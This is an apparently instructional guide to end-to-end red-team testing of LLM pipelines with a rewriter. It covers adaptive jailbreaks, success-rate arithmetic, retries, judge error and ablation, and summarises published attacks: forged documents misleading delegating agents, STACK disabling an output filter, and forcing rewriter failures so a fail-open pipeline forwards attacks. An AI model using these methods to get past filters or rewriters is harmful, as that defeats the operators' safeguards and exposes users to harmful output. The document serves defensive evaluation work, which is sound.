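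The lost warning is a plausible but unproven explanation. Nobody randomized what the reports contained, and in the test with the expert's note, reports without the warning did not lead to more errors. Opus also took about half as many steps when it delegated, so it may have had fewer chances to check.

Wang and Mannby conclude that the weakest agent determines a system's safety, which is somewhat too strong. With several forged documents, the combined system made 75 errors and Haiku alone made 136, so the orchestrator prevented many. With the expert's note, the totals were close, at 20 and 22, but only five questions were in both sets of errors, so a tester could not have predicted the system's errors from a list of Haiku's.

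The researchers also forced the strong models to delegate, by removing Opus's file tools and instructing Codex to delegate, so the results do not show how often these products would make such errors if they could choose when to read the files themselves. Both products resisted forgeries that contained an explicit instruction to the reader, the usual form of prompt injection. Delegation made little difference when the strong model already believed the forgery. A forged correction without the two flaws misled Opus 175 times when it worked alone and 173 times when it delegated. The attack also failed in a code repository, where an agent could check the facts with a single search.

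## How to design and report a test of the whole pipeline

The first step in designing an end-to-end test is to write down what the attacker can observe and where the attacker's input enters the pipeline, for example in a user's message or in an email that an agent retrieves.

The usual access classes don't cover how well an attacker can distinguish a pipeline's components. McKenzie and colleagues also specify whether the attacker can query each component alone, can only tell which one blocked a request, or sees only the final result. For a rewriter, the tester should also state whether the attacker can read the rewritten text.

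The test set needs attacks, the plain harmful requests they were built from, and ordinary requests. Someone should check that the harmful requests are in fact harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests about political activities from a published jailbreak study and judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable, so a system that answered those nine would have looked unsafe without clearly breaking the policy.

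The ordinary requests should include some that merely sound dangerous, because these reveal needless refusals. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for testing language models against jailbreaks, includes two collections of such requests, one with 250 handwritten prompts and one with 1,000 generated ones. The tester also needs everyday requests with specific details, like the nut-free dinner for four, to find out whether a rewriter drops any of those details.

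### Which runs to make

| Input | Bare target model | Whole pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | Normal quality and refusals | Cost of the intermediary to ordinary users |
| Plain harmful requests | Compliance without an attack | Effect of rewriting alone on compliance |
| Attacks made for the bare model | Strength of the attack without a defence | Static attack |
| Attacks made for the pipeline | Optional | Adaptive attack |

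The bare model and the pipeline need the same model version, settings and number of tries. The way the software groups requests can also affect the answers. *AdversariaLLM* reports a test of Llama 3.1 8B with random sampling turned off. When a standard library processed prompts of different lengths together, only 19% of the 256-token answers matched those the model gave when it processed each prompt alone. The paper's own toolbox raised this to 71%. A tester who runs the bare model in batches and the pipeline one request at a time could mistake such differences for effects of the rewriter.

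The adaptive attacker should search for attacks with the rewriter in place, and the tester should score the resulting attacks on requests that the search did not use. If the test compares several defences, they should all refuse the same share of harmless queries, as in the comparison by McKenzie and colleagues, so that none scores better simply by refusing more.

For each attempt, the tester should save the original input, the rewritten text, each filter's decision, the final output and the judge's verdict. *AdversariaLLM* also stores every token the model received, including the system message. This is useful because some models' prompt formats insert the current date, so the same test can send slightly different input on another day.

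### Where the attacks succeed

The following figures are invented. A tester has 200 attacks, of which 120 succeed on the bare model. The tester runs all 200 through a pipeline with a rewriter and uses the log to sort them by what the rewriter did to them. An attack is "intact" if the part that makes it work, such as a suffix or a planted instruction, reached the target model unchanged. The attacker then adapts the 200 attacks to the rewriter, and the tester repeats the count.

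| What the rewriter did | Static attacks | Successes | Adaptive attacks | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 20 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Altered the attack | 140 | 7 | 40 | 2 |
| Carried it intact | 40 | 24 | 150 | 90 |
| Total | 200 | 31 (15.5%) | 200 | 92 (46%) |

The ASR of the pipeline is the sum, over the three outcomes s, of how common each outcome is and how often it leads to success:

ASR = Σ P(s) × P(success | s).

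For the static attacks this gives 0.70 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.155, and for the adaptive ones 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.46. In both tests, altered attacks succeed 5% of the time and intact ones 60% of the time. The whole increase comes from the share of attacks that the rewriter leaves intact, which rises from 20% to 75%. From the totals alone, the developer could not tell whether the attacker had learned to get past the rewriter or to write attacks that work better on the target model.

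Here, intact attacks succeed at the same rate as attacks on the bare model, but in real data the two rates may differ. A paraphraser tends to remove gibberish and keep plain language, so the attacks that get through may be weaker or stronger than average.

The judge should score the final answer against the attacker's original goal, not the rewritten request. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how far a result can shift when the model performs a different task. One of their attacks translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and translated the answers back. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of these attacks as successful across three models, while a Qwen3 model that scored how specifically and convincingly each answer met the request counted 2.7%.

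Disagreement alone does not show which judge is wrong, and nobody had validated the Qwen3 judge for this purpose. But when the researchers read 50 of Vicuna's final answers, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. A rewriter could confuse a model in the same way if its output looked like a text to correct or summarize.

Some attacks can also fool the judge model that scores the answers. STACK, for example, makes the target model repeat a string that disables the output filter, so McKenzie and colleagues removed that string from the answer before the judge scored it.

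### Successes that the rewriter created

The drop from 120 successes to 31 does not mean that the rewriter stopped 89 attacks and did no harm. To find out, the tester has to match the two results for each attack. Suppose the records look like this:

| | Pipeline: success | Pipeline: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model: success | 26 | 94 | 120 |
| Bare model: failure | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Total | 31 | 169 | 200 |

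The rewriter seems to have stopped 94 attacks and caused five others to succeed. The table's marginal totals would be the same if it had caused none of the 31 successes, or all of them.

Those five need a closer look, because chance or judge error could also produce them. An attack that succeeds 10% of the time on each system will fail on the bare model and succeed on the pipeline in 9% of paired runs. And if the judge mislabels 5% of failures as successes, about four of the 80 attacks that failed on the bare model would appear to be new successes even if the rewriter had created none. The tester should rerun the five several times on both systems and have a person read the answers. If the successes persist, the logged rewrites may show what the rewriter added or removed.

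### Repeated attempts against a random rewriter

An average of 15.5% per try can describe very different pipelines. Suppose that the rewriter carries any attack intact a quarter of the time, that an intact attack then succeeds with probability 0.62, and that altered attacks never succeed. Every prompt has a success probability of 0.25 × 0.62 = 0.155 on each try. For ten independent tries at the same prompt, the probability of at least one success is

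1 − (1 − 0.155)¹⁰ ≈ 0.81.

Now suppose that the rewriter always carries the same quarter of the attacks intact and never the others. The single-try average is still 0.155, but retrying helps only with that quarter:

0.25 × [1 − (1 − 0.62)¹⁰] ≈ 0.25.

| What the tester counts | Every prompt at 0.155 | A quarter at 0.62, the rest at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| One try succeeds | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| At least one of ten tries at the same prompt succeeds | 81% | 25% |
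| At least one of ten tries succeeds, each at a randomly drawn prompt | 81% | 81% |
| All of three tries at the same prompt succeed | 0.4% | 6.0% |

The second row describes an attacker who wants a particular answer, and the third describes one who will accept any harmful answer. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) makes the same distinction. To estimate the risk over many tries, it uses a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, to model how the probability of success varies across prompts. A few tries per prompt cannot distinguish a probability of zero from one of 0.5%, so predictions for thousands of tries depend heavily on the assumed curve.

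*The Great Pretender* (2026) considers the stricter measure in the last row, which counts an attack only if every try succeeds. This measure is relevant to an attacker who gets one chance, for example with a planted document, and needs to know that the attack will work. The second pipeline is more vulnerable on this measure.

Chouldechova and colleagues found such a difference in spread in real data. When they varied Llama 2's sampling settings, about 20% of single tries succeeded at all but the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

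A tester does not have to run a separate experiment for each number of tries. If M saved tries at a prompt include k successes, the probability that N tries drawn from them at random include at least one success is

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N),

where C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N tries from M. With 50 saved tries, five successes and N = 10, the result is 69%. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) uses such an estimate and warns that it describes an attacker's repeated attempts only if the tries genuinely differ. In one of its own tests the prompt never changed and the model's sampling was off, so a hundred tries were close to a single try repeated. The paper recommends reporting the number of distinct answers per prompt, divided by the number of tries. For a pipeline the tester should count distinct rewrites as well, since a random rewriter may keep returning the same text.

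An operator could make the rewriter deterministic so that attackers gain nothing by resubmitting the same input. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) recommends this for image defences. If a random classifier labels an attacked image correctly with probability p, it labels it correctly on all N submissions with probability pᴺ, whereas a classifier with fixed randomness gives the same answer each time. Fixed randomness also makes tests easier to repeat.

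Reducing randomness lowered accuracy under attack in some cases. Against one strong attack, DiffPure kept 88% accuracy with its normal randomness, 83% when it alternated between two noise patterns, and 67% with a single pattern. Even when a text rewriter is deterministic, an attacker can change a comma and get a new rewrite, so the tester should try small variations of each prompt. Repeating the exact same prompt can also succeed if the target model still samples its answers.

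### Budgets, judges and margins of error

The number of tries can decide which attack looks stronger. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that uses a fictional scenario with one that repeatedly rewords the request. On Vicuna, the fictional scenario succeeded on 32% of requests with one answer per request, and rewording succeeded on 64% with five searches of up to five rounds each. With five answers for the scenario and one search of five rounds for rewording, the scenario succeeded on 66% and rewording on 16%. The attacks still used different amounts of computation in the second comparison, because rewording makes extra model calls.

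*AdversariaLLM* records queries, elapsed time and arithmetic operations separately for finding an attack and for sampling answers with it. The separation is useful because an optimizer such as GCG uses nearly all its compute on the search, while an attack that resubmits random variations uses it on sampling answers. The toolbox treats defences as part of the model and does not yet directly support external ones such as SmoothLLM, so a tester with a rewriter has to add it and count its calls separately. On a hosted service the operator pays for those calls, but an attacker who practises on a private copy also pays for the calls made there.

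The toolbox also rejects token sequences that no typed text could produce. Earlier tools checked the suffix alone, so they missed tokens that merge where it meets the surrounding text. The toolbox's stricter check found additional impossible candidates in 94% of 3,000 GCG runs. Together with other tokenization fixes, it raised the measured ASR by up to 28% on some models, because the optimizer no longer pursued attacks that would not have worked as text.

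More tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly reports success for 1% of failed answers, independently each time, 50 failed tries will produce at least one false success with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5%. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 each of 50 unchanged harmful requests 100 times. The refusal-phrase judge reported at least one success for every request, a trained classifier did so for 80% of requests, and the Qwen3 judge for 50%. One researcher's informal reading gave about 42%. The experiment shows why an attack with 100 tries needs a baseline that gives the plain request 100 tries.

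JudgeZoo, the companion to *AdversariaLLM*, includes 13 published judges and warns the user when a setting differs from the original. The tester can run several judges on the same saved answers, then have people label the disagreements and a random sample of the rest. The random sample is necessary because the judges may all make the same mistake. The labels should cover answers from both the bare model and the pipeline. Where possible, the final judge should not be the one that guided the attack.

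Every rate also needs a confidence interval. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives 11–21% for the invented 31 successes in 200 and 39–53% for the 92 successes after adaptation, so the increase is much too large to be due to chance. Small samples give much wider intervals. With no successes in ten attacks, the interval still reaches 28%.

These intervals assume that the results are independent. Trying each of 50 requests a hundred times provides much less information than trying 5,000 different requests once each, and five paraphrases of one prompt provide less than five unrelated prompts. The intervals also don't account for luck in the search for the attack, which the tester can measure only by repeating the search from different random starting points.

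### What happens when the rewriter fails

When a rewriter refuses, times out or returns nothing, the pipeline can reject the request or forward the original input. The test has to cover whichever policy the operator has chosen.

In the worked example, the pipeline rejected the 20 static attacks that the rewriter refused. If it had forwarded them, and they had succeeded at the bare model's rate of 60%, there would have been 12 more successes, and the ASR would have risen from 15.5% to 21.5%. An attacker who knew that the pipeline forwards inputs when the rewriter fails could raise the ASR further by causing failures on purpose, for instance with a text too long for the rewriter. If every attack caused a failure, the ASR would be 60%, the same as for the bare model.

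Rejecting the request closes this route, but it also means that every rewriter fault leads to a refusal, even on ordinary messages. Running the rewriter again is a compromise, though it gives the attacker another randomly sampled rewrite. Choosing between these policies requires the rewriter's failure rate, which can be measured on the ordinary requests in the test set.

Failed calls should stay in the results. Leaving the 20 refused attacks out of the worked example would change the result from 31 of 200 (15.5%) to 31 of 180 (17.2%) and hide the rewriter's refusals. Refusals and technical faults also need separate counts, because a network error during the test would otherwise look like a blocked attack.

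### Finding out which component did the work

Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, tested defences separately and together on small programs that imitated a language-model service. One program had no defence, and another had only a filter that refused prompts containing phrases typical of known attacks. A third had only budget controls, which capped answer length, restricted the choice of model and allowed five requests per second. The last combined these defences and added a login for its tools and a filter for private data. The table shows how many signs of each weakness the scanner found.

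| Weakness | No defence | Refusal filter only | Budget controls only | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure of sensitive data | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Unprotected tools | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Leak of the system prompt | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlimited consumption | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The scanner found no jailbreaks with the budget controls in place, but it had sent requests so quickly that the rate limit rejected many of them. The controls did not check the content of prompts, so a slower attacker would have got through.

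The same fault distorted a second test, which used 60 prompts and 300 paraphrases of them. At first, the services with a rate limit appeared to block 98–100%. After Maiorano added a pause between requests, the budget controls blocked none, and the full set of defences blocked 10% of the original prompts and 2% of the paraphrases, the same rates as the refusal filter alone.

Maiorano also put Gemini 2.5 Flash behind the full set of defences and again measured the same rates. Maiorano did not test Gemini without the filter and does not claim that its safety training is weak in general, though the matching rates might suggest that the training added nothing in this setup. The test also detected refusals by the filter's fixed wording, so it could have missed refusals that Gemini phrased differently. An earlier version searched for "I'm sorry", which one program included in its ordinary replies,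 so it could count those replies as refusals.

A developer who wants to know whether a rewriter is still worth keeping needs to measure the effect of removing it from the full pipeline, not of adding it to an unprotected system. Suppose, with invented figures, that attacks succeed 60% of the time without a defence, 20% with either a rewriter or a filter, and 18% with both. Adding either defence to the unprotected system lowers the success rate by 40 percentage points, but removing either from the pair raises it by only two, because they mostly stop the same attacks.

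Testing every combination of k components takes 2ᵏ configurations, or eight for a rewriter, an input filter and an output filter. A smaller test uses five: the full pipeline, the model alone, and the pipeline with each component removed in turn. The attacker should adapt to each configuration, since part of an attack designed for the full pipeline may be wasted on a component that is no longer there.

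### Retesting after a change

A result applies to one combination of rewriter, instructions, target model, filters and settings. When any of these changes, the tester can first replay the saved attacks and compare the new log with the old one. A change in the share of attacks that the rewriter refuses, alters or passes on intact points to the rewriter. A change in how often intact attacks succeed points to the target model or a later filter. If only the target model has changed, the tester can feed it the saved rewrites so that the rewriter's randomness doesn't affect the comparison.

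A replay is only a static test, so the changed pipeline also needs a new adaptive attack and another run of the ordinary requests.

The published report should give the component versions and settings, the attacker's access and budget, the policy for rewriter failures, and the judge's error rates. It should also include the counts by stage and the matched results for each prompt. An operator may reasonably withhold the rewriter's exact instructions, but should then say whether the attacker in the test knew them.
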